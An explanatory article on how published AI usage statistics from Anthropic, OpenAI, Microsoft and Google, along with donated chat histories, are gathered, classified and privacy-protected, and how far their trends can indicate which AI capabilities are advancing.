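# What AI usage data can and cannot show about which capabilities are advancing

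## What is usage data, and why read it as a sign of AI progress?

AI usage data are records of what people ask AI systems to do, or statistics made from those records. Most come from the companies that run the systems, since they hold the conversations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began publishing such statistics in February 2025 under the name Economic Index. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published a paper later that year and then began a regularly updated series called Signals. Microsoft and Google have published studies of their own assistants. In each case, software sorts the conversations into categories so that staff need not read them, and the company releases the totals.

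These series exist mainly to track how AI affects work. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin et al., 2025), the first Economic Index paper, presented usage tracking as a source of "leading indicators" of AI's future impact on the economy. The same figures might also show which AI capabilities are improving. If people start handing much more legal drafting to a chatbot, the models may have become better at it, and someone watching the figures might learn this sooner than someone waiting for test results.

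### What the figures count

The basic measure is usage share, the percentage of sampled conversations, messages or tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) in one category. In the data dictionary for Signals, OpenAI writes the central series as P(topic | month), the share of a month's messages about a given topic. Because the shares add up to 100%, a topic's share can fall even as its number of messages grows. If translation requests rise from 10 million to 15 million a month while all messages double from 100 million to 200 million, translation's share drops from 10% to 7.5%. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of Microsoft's workplace assistant, gives this caution about one of its own trends.

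A domain is a field of tasks, such as software, mathematics or legal drafting. It is worth tracking ability in each domain separately because models improve faster in some than in others. Developers can train a model intensively on problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums or code with tests. It is much harder to train a model on work that only an experienced person can judge, and there is little written material on some of that work. A new model may therefore be far better than its predecessor at programming but hardly better at negotiating a lease.

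The published categories match domains only roughly. Signals groups calculation, data analysis and programming under "technical help", so a jump in mathematics alone would be hard to see. Other series use the finer categories of O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks and activities. Its middle level has 332 work activities, which are categories of work found across occupations.

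A model's capability is what it can do under good conditions, whether or not anyone asks it to. OpenAI uses the word differently when it instructs its topic-labeling program to select "the capability the user is clearly interested in". That label records what the user wanted, and the model's answer may have been poor. Researchers usually measure capability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which they run on models to compare them.

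People reach a model through a product surface, such as a chat window, a coding tool or an API (which lets other software call the model). The same model can be available through several surfaces, and people bring different tasks to each. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only ChatGPT accounts that individuals manage for themselves. It excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, so OpenAI warns that it probably understates business and technical use.

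Some surfaces are agents, AI systems that carry out many steps with tools after one instruction. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming, the user writes a prompt, and Claude reads files, edits code and runs commands before the user writes again. This makes message counts hard to interpret. Somebody may send twenty messages to fix a bug with a chatbot's help, but only one to have an agent fix it. If one message is now enough because the model is better, progress has reduced the number of messages about programming.

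### From use to ability

Inferring capability from use assumes that people hand over a task when the result is worth the trouble of writing the request, checking the answer and doing the work anyway if the answer is bad. Suppose that summarising a contract by hand takes an hour, while asking a model and checking its summary takes ten minutes. If the chance that the summary is usable is *p*, handing over the task takes 10 + 60(1 − *p*) minutes on average, because a bad summary leaves the hour's work still to do. This is less than 60 minutes when *p* exceeds one in six.

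Suppose a new model raises the share of usable contract summaries from one in ten to one in two. People who tried the old model and gave up now come back with more contracts. Requests for these summaries, once nearly absent from the records, become common, and an analyst who sees this infers that *p* has crossed the threshold. So when people start giving models a new kind of task, it may be one that models have only recently become able to do.

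This threshold differs from task to task. If checking the summary took fifty minutes, handing the task over would save time only when *p* exceeded five in six, and the same improvement from one in ten to one in two would not show up in usage data.

Some researchers treat usage as evidence of what AI can do. *Where can AI be used?* (Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues, 2026) sorted 13,275 AI applications and a worldwide count of 20.8 million robots into a tree of work activities, and took the intensity of use at each point as an indicator of how far AI is applicable there. It then assumed that if AI is applicable to a general activity, it is probably applicable to more specific versions of it. If AI can write, for example, it can probably write reports and emails, though perhaps not deeply personal love letters. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied conversations with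 Microsoft's Bing Copilot, and counted a work activity as one that AI can potentially assist with or perform once it made up 0.05% of the activity in the sample.

Both studies examine where AI is applicable. Using their results to learn something new about AI progress requires three claims that are easy to confuse: that use reflects usefulness, that a change in use reflects a change in capability, and that use changes before benchmarks do. Each claim needs all the support the previous one needs, plus more.

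**Use reflects usefulness.** This is the safest of the three. Asking and checking take time, and large numbers of people would be unlikely to keep spending that time month after month if they got nothing from it. But usefulness is only a loose guide to ability, since even a mediocre first draft can help someone who would otherwise face a blank page. Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) say in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* that a completed conversation does not guarantee that the user reached the goal or saved any time. Evidently for similar reasons, Tomlinson and colleagues combined their threshold with estimates of whether the AI completed the task and how much of the activity it could cover. They set the threshold where it best separated occupations, which is sensible for ranking occupations but does not show that ability begins at 0.05%.

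Lack of use is even weaker evidence that AI lacks a capability, because it has many causes. Cai and colleagues found no AI applications under activities such as "Authorize" and "Assign", and suggested that human preferences, accountability and organisational norms might explain this. A manager may well keep the power to approve spending even if a model would approve the same items. Usage records also leave out people who have not taken up AI at all, as Iscenko and colleagues note of their own data.

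**Use can change without a change in capability.** Even if use tracks usefulness perfectly, usefulness depends on more than the model. In the contract example, a button that uploads the file makes asking quicker, and a busier office makes the saved hour worth more. The mix of users can also change. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed individual users of Bing Copilot and traced shifts in overall use mainly to newcomers who differed from earlier users, while individual habits barely changed. In its September 2025 report, Anthropic noted that changes in the use of Claude had coincided with better models, new product features and a broader group of users. A usage share alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

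Usage also depends on the success rate people expect, which may be out of date or wrong. In an Anthropic survey linked to usage records, respondents who delegated more to Claude also thought AI could do more of their work. Anthropic offered two explanations. Delegation may be "informative about capabilities", because people who hand over whole tasks see the results, or people who already believed in the model may be more willing to delegate. If the second explanation is right, advertising could increase delegation even if the model had not improved.

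Capability can also improve without usage rising. Once a model is good enough to be worth using for a task, further improvement may not bring new requests. A model that goes from producing a usable contract summary half the time to 95% of the time has improved a lot, but everyone with contracts to summarise may already have been using it.

Benchmark scores change before usage does, at least for an ordinary release, because a company can test a model before the public has it. Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks* summarises an interview with Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Cotra points out that companies decide when to announce scores and typically do so when they release a model. Users can only start using the model that day, and then they have to discover what has changed. Cotra worries that a company might withhold a much stronger model and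 announce nothing, in which case neither public scores nor public usage data would reveal it.

Usage data could reveal progress before benchmarks do where no good benchmark exists, or where models already score near the maximum and the benchmark cannot register further gains. It could also do so where benchmarks are too "clean and contained", in Cotra's words, to reflect the messiness of the world. Tomlinson and colleagues grant that benchmarks evaluate success more thoroughly than their own measures do, but object that people write the tasks by hand, so they may not match what users bring. They cite a meta-analysis which found that benchmarks of occupational tasks lean towards software development. If so, usage data is most likely to give early notice of progress in the fields that test makers have neglected.

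Handa and colleagues meant their "leading indicators" to precede economic effects. Usage could change well before wages or output and still lag behind every benchmark.

### The main sources

The early editions of Anthropic's index were snapshots of usage. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) put the first edition's sample at around a million conversations over seven days, while Handa and colleagues give more than four million for their paper as a whole. The January 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) used records from November 2025 and added estimates of task complexity, Claude's autonomy and whether Claude succeeded. The fifth edition, which PPC Land reported in March 2026, covered one week in February. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic replaced the seven-day samples with continuous sampling, which was detailed enough to show hourly patterns. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and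 persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a separate report, covers only Claude Code.

OpenAI's 2025 paper drew on about a million messages from logged-in adults, according to Sherwood News. Signals continues that work monthly, using the same sorting instructions. Microsoft's studies cover several Copilot products, including Bing Copilot and the workplace assistant. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes and Spielman, 2025) covers the general Copilot from January to September 2025, according to IBM.

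Outside researchers have much less data to work with. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reported that only researchers at the leading AI companies still had access to detailed records, which limits independent checking. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that such data is "concentrated in a handful of labs". In the pilot it describes, Anthropic ran analyses designed by outside groups, using about 250,000 conversations each for Stanford, Oxford and METR.

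Other researchers have studied usage without getting their data from the companies. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing what they typed. Hicke and Tomlinson warn that heavy users are over-represented in it. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), researchers recruited 300 people who used their right under European data protection law to obtain their ChatGPT histories and then donated them. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) applies OpenAI's categories to conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) infers the purpose of a ChatGPT visit from the websites people open in the minutes before and after it, without using any conversations.

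| Source | Product | Period | Sample | Unit counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Economic Index, per Axios | Claude.ai | Seven days; published February 2025 | About 1 million | Conversation |
| Fifth Economic Index, per PPC Land | Claude.ai, API | 5–12 February 2026 | 1 million | Conversation |
| June 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic | Claude chat, Cowork (an agent), Claude Code, API | Spring 2026, continuous | A slice of each day's use | Conversation or session |
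| Claude Code report, Anthropic | Claude Code | October 2025 – April 2026 | About 400,000 | Session |
| OpenAI's 2025 paper, per Sherwood News | ChatGPT | May 2024 – June 2025 | About 1 million | Message |
| Signals, OpenAI | ChatGPT Free, Go, Plus, Pro | July 2024 – September 2026 | 100,000 a month in version 1.0 | Message |
| Tomlinson and colleagues | Bing Copilot, US | January – September 2024 | 200,000 | Conversation |
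| Costa-Gomes and Spielman | Copilot | January – September 2025 | 37.5 million | Conversation |
| Counts and colleagues | M365 Copilot Chat | June – September 2025; February 2026 | About 5.5 million | Prompt or conversation |
| Iscenko and colleagues | Gemini app, AI Mode, API | 6–19 April 2026 | 14.7 million | Interaction |
| WildChat, as filtered by Hicke and Tomlinson | OpenAI models on a public site | March 2023 – July 2025 | 2.5 million | Conversation |
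| *Bowling with ChatGPT* | ChatGPT | Donors' own histories | 300 people | Conversation |

Percentages from different rows are not interchangeable, even for the same product. If a person has one ten-message conversation about code and ten one-message conversations about recipes, code makes up half of their messages but only one in eleven of their conversations.

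## How are private conversations sorted into domains without people reading them?

Anthropic's Clio program forms its categories from the conversations it sorts, while OpenAI and Microsoft draw up a list of categories first and have a language model choose from it. Both approaches produce errors, which matter most in small domains, where a newly useful ability is likely to show up first.

### Clio forms its own categories

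Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Clio, a system in which Claude does most of the reading. Suppose a landlord asks Claude to add a clause about dogs to the lease of a flat at a named address. Clio first extracts facets, which are attributes of the conversation such as its language, length and task. It can count the turns directly, but a model has to describe the task and is told to omit anything private. The description might be "draft a pet clause for a residential lease", without the address.

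Clio then turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm sorts these embeddings into clusters. It places *k* points among them, assigns each embedding to its nearest point, moves each point to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. A larger *k* gives narrower clusters. A model reads a sample of descriptions from each cluster and writes a title and a summary. The cluster with the pet clause might be titled "Draft and revise rental agreements". Since there can be thousands of clusters, Clio also arranges them in a hierarchy with a few dozen broad categories at the top.

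Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, so a thousand similar requests from one business would not form a cluster. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside study of Clio's privacy, gives 50 chats as an example minimum. A model then checks the remaining summaries and removes any that contain private information. When Tamkin and colleagues audited a run on 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the remaining clusters. They offer no mathematical guarantee of privacy, because Clio's summaries are free text. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it drops the size minimums and the final check, and a few authorised staff can read flagged conversations.

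The size limits make it harder to spot progress early. If thirty tax advisers start giving Claude a kind of return it could not handle before, Clio may discard their cluster or merge it into a larger one about tax. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for identifying rare behaviour and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

Trends are also hard to measure, because a later run produces new clusters whose boundaries need not match the old ones. For the Economic Index, Handa and colleagues had Clio match conversations to O\*NET's existing list of tasks, which makes it possible to compare editions. But with a fixed list, a use nobody thought to include goes into the closest existing category, even if the fit is poor.

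### OpenAI and Microsoft start from a list

For its 2025 paper, *How People Use ChatGPT*, OpenAI picked about 1.1 million conversations at random and then one message from each. A tool called Privacy Filter removed personal details, and gpt-5-mini, a small language model, labelled the message. OpenAI calls the results shares of messages, but because it took one message per conversation, long conversations count no more than short ones. The paper's weights adjust for each day's message volume but do not correct this. If programming conversations became longer but no more common, the measured programming share would not change.

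A message often makes no sense by itself. For example, "10 more" is unclear without the user's previous request for three cultural activities to do with teenagers. OpenAI therefore gives the labeling model up to ten earlier messages as context. It also cuts each message off at 5,000 characters, because long inputs can make the labels less consistent, so the model may not receive all of a pasted contract or program.

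The model chooses one of 24 labels, which OpenAI groups into seven topics. Separate prompts ask whether the message is for work, what kind of help the user wants, and which of O\*NET's 332 work activities it resembles, with "Ambiguous" as an option. The topic labels mix subjects with purposes. A student's request to explain an equation could be labeled "tutoring or teaching", which falls under practical guidance, or "mathematical calculation", which falls under technical help. If models improved at mathematics and students responded by asking for more explanations, use recorded as technical help might not rise at all.

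At Microsoft, Tomlinson and colleagues also used O\*NET's work activities, but they labelled each conversation separately for what the user was trying to do and what the AI did. If a user asks how to clear a paper jam, the user is operating office equipment and the AI is teaching someone to operate it. This distinction helps in judging capability, because more questions about printers would be evidence that AI can explain printers, but not that it can clear a paper jam. One conversation can also count towards several activities, whereas OpenAI's prompts allow only one choice.

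OpenAI does not use the same categories in all its research. *Work at the Frontier* examines whether people use ChatGPT for tasks that belong to other occupations. For that paper, OpenAI sorted more than 800,000 work-related messages into O\*NET's detailed activities, with up to nine earlier messages as context, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI finds users venturing beyond their job roles with ChatGPT*. O\*NET has 2,087 of these activities, so their shares are not directly comparable with those of the broader activities in Signals.

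A detailed list of categories can still give coarse results. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compares workers' survey answers about their use of AI with measures from chat logs, and concludes that the chat-log measures tend to put too many conversations into generic activities that many occupations share. For instance, a nurse's request for a leaflet on wound care might count as preparing documents. If models became much better at clinical writing, the extra requests would then go into the same category as memos from other occupations.

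### Noise and suppression in OpenAI Signals

Signals publishes numbers instead of descriptions, so OpenAI can give a kind of privacy guarantee that Clio lacks. Signals uses differential privacy, which adds random noise to the counts so that the published figures would look much the same with or without any one message. A number called epsilon (ε) sets how similar they must be. Adding or removing one message can make any published result at most *e*^ε times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance, δ. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

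Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues released *OpenAI Signals v3.0* in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reports that the release uses an ε of 1 for July to September 2026 and a looser setting for earlier months. An ε of 1 means that including or removing one record can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most about 2.7. The release samples a million messages a month, up from 300,000, and omits any table entry, such as programming messages in September, with 100 or fewer weighted requests. The weights keep each day's share of the sample in line with its share of actual messages.

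In the documentation for version 1.0, OpenAI explains how it sets the noise. The program counts the messages in each category, adds a random number to each count, and only then calculates shares. The random numbers come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. To find σ, OpenAI first works out Δ, a measure of how much one message could alter all the published counts together. In version 1.0 a message could enter 21 sets of counts with a weight of at most 1.5 in each, so Δ = √(21 × 1.5²) ≈ 6.87. The noise must then satisfy

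Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − *e*^ε Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ,

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. Signals samples only a tiny fraction *q* of all messages, so any particular message is probably not in the data at all. This already protects it, and OpenAI can replace ε in the formula with the larger value ln(1 + (*e*^ε − 1)/*q*), and δ with δ/*q*, which reduces the noise needed.

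The noise is small. ChatGPT's consumer plans handled about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, or roughly 80 billion a month. With that volume, a sample of a million, an ε of 1 and the other settings of version 1.0, σ is about three messages. A domain with 0.5% of messages has about 5,000 in the sample, so an error of three messages is about 0.06% of its count.

Suppressing categories with fewer than 100 messages matters more, especially in small samples. In a worldwide monthly table of a million messages, 100 messages is 0.01%. But suppose one country supplies 20,000 of the million, and a third of its messages are for work. A work activity there needs about 1.5% of the country's work messages to appear in the table, so legal drafting could triple from 0.4% to 1.2% and still be missing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) presents figures for 165 work activities, about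 half of the 332 in O\*NET. In version 1.0, OpenAI combined rare activities into a single "Other" group, so readers can't identify growth in any one of them.

Rounding can also hide small changes. Version 1.0 gives shares to three decimal places, or a tenth of a percentage point. A domain could grow from 0.46% to 0.54% of messages, a rise of 17%, and appear as 0.5% in both months.

### How often are the labels right?

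To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues had a model write 19,476 conversations on known topics in several languages. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are probably harder to sort, because people change the subject, leave things out and ask for things that fit no category well. Even a 6% error rate is larger than many domains' share of conversations, so the conversations wrongly placed in a small domain could outnumber those that belong there.

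OpenAI compared its model's labels with those that people gave to conversations from WildChat, a public collection. *How People Use ChatGPT* reports that the model's guesses "correlate highly with human guesses", but notes that many of its categories concern the user's intent, which nobody can observe directly. A high overall correlation is reassuring about large topics such as writing, but the model can still do poorly on a rare label. WildChat also has an unusual mix of requests. Tamkin and colleagues found that many of its users asked for prompts to feed to image generators. The classifier may therefore be more or less accurate on ChatGPT's own traffic than on WildChat.

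The clearest figures by category concern Anthropic's safety classifiers, which flag conversations that may break its rules. Tamkin and colleagues compared these flags with a separate rating by Claude, which they treated as correct. The classifiers flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster of requests for extreme sexual and violent fiction, but only 31% in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged requests for résumé advice and for Dungeons & Dragons character statistics. Topic labels do a different job, but their accuracy probably varies similarly between domains. If so, a system's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy in any single domain.

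### How errors distort a small domain

Suppose 0.5% of messages are about patent drafting. The classifier catches 90% of them, but it also wrongly labels 0.5% of all other messages as patent drafting. The correctly labeled messages make up 0.9 × 0.5% = 0.45% of all messages, and the wrongly labeled ones make up 0.5% × 99.5% ≈ 0.50%. The measured share is about 0.95%, and more than half of the messages in the category are not about patent drafting.

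Now suppose a better model comes out and patent drafting doubles to 1% of messages. The measured share becomes 0.90% + 0.50% = 1.40%. This is a rise of only 47%, because the number of wrongly labelled messages has hardly changed.

In general, if *t* is the true share, *c* the proportion of the domain that the classifier catches and *f* the proportion of everything else that it wrongly adds, the measured share is

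*m* = *ct* + *f*(1 − *t*).

Solving for *t* gives the correction:

*t* = (*m* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*).

For the first month this is (0.9475% − 0.5%) / (90% − 0.5%) = 0.5%, the true share. The equation for *m* also shows that the measured share changes by *c* − *f* times the true change. Here *c* − *f* is 0.895, so a true increase of 0.5 percentage points is measured as about 0.45. The errors therefore distort differences in percentage points much less than they distort growth rates, as long as the error rates stay the same.

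A larger sample does not correct the classifier's errors. With *n* messages and a measured share *m*, the standard error from sampling is √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*). For a share of 0.95% and a million messages, this is about 0.01 percentage points. The classifier's errors have shifted the share by 0.45 points, some 46 times as much. OpenAI's move from 300,000 messages to a million makes smaller groups visible but does not reduce this shift.

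Correcting the share requires good estimates of *c* and *f*, and *f* is hard to measure. If an analyst assumed that *f* was 0.5% when it was really 0.4%, the corrected share would be 0.5% instead of 0.61%. To estimate *f* to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence, people would have to check about 19,000 messages from outside the domain. According to *How People Use ChatGPT*, the manual checks that Handa and colleagues describe covered 100 flagged conversations and 100 random ones. If *f* were 0.5%, a random sample of 100 conversations from outside the domain would include no wrongly added ones about 60% of the time.

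Larger checks are difficult because these systems are meant to keep staff from reading what users write. Companies can run the checks on public conversations instead, but *f* depends on what else people are asking about. A patent classifier may often mistake trademark questions for patent work but never mistake recipes for it. If trademark questions became more common, *f* would rise, and so would the measured share of patent drafting.

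### When a series breaks

Changing the classifier can have the same effect. If a company switches to a new labelling model and *f* goes from 0.5% to 0.7%, the measured share of patent drafting rises from 0.95% to 1.15%, even though users are asking for the same things as before. Tamkin and colleagues planned to keep updating Clio to the latest Claude models to improve its privacy protections, and each update could also change the labels.

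A new list of categories changes how messages are sorted. If a company adds a label for spreadsheets, some requests that used to count as data analysis will count as spreadsheet requests instead, and data analysis will appear to decline.

The sample can change too, as it did with Signals. The documentation that Rijo quotes in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026) states that version 3.0 uses the same prompts as the 2025 paper. OpenAI nevertheless restated the earlier months, and the figures for mid-2024 differ from those in the paper:

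| Share of messages in mid-2024 | 2025 paper | Signals v3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36% | 34.1% |
| Practical guidance | About 29% | 26.1% |
| Technical help | 12% | 13.5% |
| Multimedia | 2% | 2.0% |
| Not related to work | 53% (June) | 48.4% (July) |

Most of these gaps are only a few points, but they are enough to reverse a trend. In version 3.0, the non-work share of messages rose from 48.4% in July 2024 to 67.8% in September 2026. The paper puts that share at 73% in June 2025, so comparing its figure with version 3.0's figure for September 2026 would suggest that ChatGPT was becoming more of a work tool. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) also notes that information-seeking has increased less than earlier data suggested.

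Part of the difference may come from whom OpenAI counts. The paper left out users who gave their age as under 18, while version 3.0 includes only accounts with a stated age of 18 or older, so it also excludes people who never stated an age. The paper also averaged its topic shares over 28 days, whereas Signals uses calendar months. It is unclear how much each change contributed. OpenAI recalculated the earlier months, so an analyst can avoid the problem by taking every figure from the same release.

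The continuous sampling that Anthropic adopted in June 2026 showed how misleading a single week can be. On 14 April, the day before the US tax filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. An edition that sampled that week would have shown a sharp rise in tax work, and the next edition would have shown a sharp fall. Continuous sampling avoids this problem in future editions, but it cannot show whether the weeks sampled for earlier editions were typical.

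Anthropic also introduced a classifier for what each conversation produces, such as an app, a report or a translation. Because the classifier is new, the June edition provides a baseline for these outputs but no trend. It combines chat and the agent Cowork into one group called "Claude conversations", so documents could become more common in that group simply because more people are using Cowork.

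Companies could repair most breaks by running the old and new methods on the same conversations for a few months and publishing both results. The cost is modest, since Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a Clio run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. Companies could also keep a fixed set of public conversations and relabel it whenever the classifier changes. Because the conversations would stay the same, any shift in their labels would come from the classifier.

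## What have the published figures shown, and do independent records agree?

Since mid-2024, the shares of ChatGPT requests that involve writing and work have both fallen substantially. People now use ChatGPT and Claude for more varied tasks, too. Conversations that ChatGPT users donated to outside researchers show a similar move away from writing, but not the same fall in work use. Because all the donated conversations are from ChatGPT, researchers cannot use them to check the figures for Claude or Microsoft's Copilot.

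### ChatGPT has moved away from writing and work

Rijo gives these shares of messages on ChatGPT's individual plans, from version 3.0 of OpenAI's Signals:

| Share of messages | July 2024 | September 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% | −12.7 |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% | +2.0 |
| Technical help | 13.5% | 4.6% | −8.9 |
| Multimedia | 2.0% | 8.8% | +6.8 |
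| All other topics | 24.3% | 37.1% | +12.8 |
| Related to work (any topic) | 51.6% | 32.2% | −19.4 |

"All other topics" is the remainder after the four named topics. Most of it is information-seeking. According to Southern, information-seeking was about as common as writing by September 2026, at roughly one message in five. That leaves about one message in six for self-expression and requests that fit no other topic.

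Practical guidance, which covers how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, and questions about health and fitness, has been the largest topic in every month since March 2025. Its share has hardly grown, so it leads mainly because writing's share has shrunk. Multimedia, which includes making and analysing images, has grown much faster. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, from August 2026, reported that multimedia was the fastest-growing use worldwide and made up more than one in ten messages in Brazil and Colombia.

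Requests for writing, work and technical help almost certainly all grew in number. The shares for writing and work each fell by a factor of about 1.6, and the share for technical help fell by a factor of about three, but total messages on ChatGPT's individual plans grew nearly sixfold in a year, from about 450 million a day in June 2024 to about 2.6 billion.

The people sending the messages also changed. Adults under 25 sent 39.3% of messages in July 2024 and 30.6% in September 2026, while the share from people aged 65 and over tripled to 2.7%. The share for users with typically feminine first names rose from 42.2% to 51.8%. Work use also differs by plan. Rijo reports that in September 2026 about a quarter of requests on the Free plan were for work, compared with 42.4% on Go, a low-cost paid plan.

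Work requests to ChatGPT have spread out over more activities. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) describes OpenAI's figures for 74 countries with data in every quarter. On average, the ten most common work activities made up 56.0% of work requests in the first quarter of 2025 and 51.1% in the third quarter of 2026. The other 155 activities OpenAI publishes now average about 0.3% of work requests each, which is small enough for classifier errors to distort them badly.

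OpenAI also groups work requests under broader headings. In the United States in early 2026, making decisions and solving problems accounted for the largest share of work requests at 21.6%, then thinking creatively at 15.6% and writing up or recording information at 11.8%. Advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year. These four headings total 58.0%, more than the top ten activities in the 74-country average, which must therefore use narrower categories. Germany looked similar, with decisions and problem-solving at 19.4%.

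### Claude's users still favour software, but less heavily

Software has been the largest use of Claude since the Economic Index began. In the first edition, in February 2025, Handa and colleagues matched about 37% of conversations to computer and mathematical occupations. Arts and media came second, with about 10%. In September 2025, Anthropic put the computer and mathematical share at 36% and reported that, over the previous eight months, education had risen from 9.3% to 12.4% of conversations and science from 6.3% to 7.2%.

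By June 2026 the computer and mathematical share was closer to 30%. Anthropic mentions this figure in passing when it compares its survey respondents' occupations with the work people give Claude. The figure may cover different products from the earlier ones, which could explain part of the decline. Conversations are also classified by task rather than by the user's job, so if a shopkeeper asks Claude to fix a website, the conversation counts as computer work.

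API requests are more often about programming than requests in the Claude.ai chat product. In the September 2025 edition, computer and mathematical tasks made up 44% of API use and 36% of Claude.ai use. The June 2026 edition also found less personal use in API traffic than in chat. An overall figure for "Claude" would therefore depend on how much API and chat traffic Anthropic included in the sample.

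Claude's most common tasks have fallen as a share of its use, as ChatGPT's have. The ten largest made up 24% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 and 19% in February 2026, according to PPC Land's account of the fifth edition. These percentages are lower than OpenAI's partly because Anthropic counts O\*NET tasks, which are narrower than work activities. The evidence of a decline is weaker for Claude than for ChatGPT because each Claude figure comes from a single week. Anthropic took the November sample just before it released a new model, Claude Opus 4.5. The release may have contributed to the decline, but two separate weeks cannot show whether the decline began earlier.

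The June 2026 edition also classifies Claude conversations by what they produced. Anthropic's classifier found an identifiable output in 93% of chat and Cowork conversations. Explanations were the most common, at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. About a third of conversations produced conversational outputs of some kind, about a third produced written deliverables, and about a sixth produced code or other technical work.

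What Claude produces depends heavily on why people are using it:

| Output | Work conversations | Coursework | Personal | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and reports | 20% | 21% | 6% | 15% |
| Explanations | 9% | 20% | 25% | 17% |

A shift from work towards personal use would therefore raise the share of explanations even if nobody's habits changed within either setting. Personal use made up around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. These shares are not directly comparable with the 67.8% of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work, because Anthropic counts coursework separately. OpenAI asks only whether a message is likely to be part of someone's work or employment, so it would normally count a student's essay as unrelated to work.

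June's edition appears to be the latest, since in mid-November 2026 Anthropic still gave 26 June as the date of the index's last update. The newest studies listed on Anthropic's *Economics* page dealt with other subjects, such as robots and agents that trade on people's behalf. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* describes one of them, a study of a single profession based on 207,049 sessions in which people used Claude for research. Data analysis made up 33.7% of those sessions, while Anthropic estimated that researchers spend 27.6% of their time on it. Surveyed scientists ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than data analysis. The study is a single snapshot, so it cannot extend the index's trends.

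### Copilot users mostly look things up and edit text

Counts and colleagues studied Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant that can draw on a company's own files, emails and meeting transcripts. They estimate that 82% to 89% of its use is for work. In one week of February 2026, requests for information or to refine existing text made up almost 60% of prompts. Users asked Copilot to edit text in nearly a quarter of all prompts. Programming, analysis and creating new content accounted for about 20%, and informal exchange or entertainment for just over 2%.

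The study's trend covers a shorter and earlier period, from June to September 2025. The share of prompts asking for information fell by 5% in that time, while the share for work on content and communication rose. On ChatGPT's individual plans, information-seeking has grown since 2024. The periods are too different to compare directly, but a change in how people use one company's assistant may not carry over to another's.

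The two products look more alike in the breadth of work they cover. Counts and colleagues removed activities below 0.05% of the total, which left 169 of O\*NET's 332 work activities in their main sample. OpenAI publishes 165. The companies use different cut-offs, so the close match is partly luck. Still, around half of O\*NET's categories hardly appear in either company's data. The gaps extend beyond manual jobs. Almost half of the activities that people in consulting do were missing from Copilot use.

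Counts and colleagues found that users were trying to do an average of 1.68 work activities per Copilot conversation, and that Copilot did an average of 3.26 for them. A classifier that assigned only one activity per conversation would miss about 40% of the users' activities. If the missed activities were mostly minor parts of larger jobs, such as a calculation inside a report, progress in them would be particularly hard to notice.

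### What donated conversations show

Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers ChatGPT conversations from 73,852 people in the United States who agreed to share them from July 2025 to June 2026. The published figures use 3.4 million conversations from 65,689 adults. A language model classified each conversation's main subject, using a list of 28 and the text the person wrote. Health and medicine was the most common subject, at 10.2% of conversations, ahead of work and making images.

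The topic shares in Signals can't show this. OpenAI's data dictionary has a detailed label for health, fitness, beauty and self-care, but the published topics include it under practical guidance.

Where the panel can be compared with company data, the daily patterns are similar. Rutgers found that work questions peak in the middle of the morning and health questions at around 5 or 6 a.m. Anthropic found that business correspondence on Claude peaks slightly at 10 to 11 a.m. and requests for sleep advice at around 5 a.m. This is mild evidence that the panel's members use AI in ordinary ways, although people with unusual interests could also follow these daily patterns.

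The panel also casts doubt on one of the smaller changes in Signals. Questions about schoolwork rose in late August, fell by half over the winter break and fell again in summer. Practical guidance includes tutoring, and its two-point rise comes from comparing a July with a September, so the school calendar alone might explain it. The calendar could hardly explain the much larger fall in writing.

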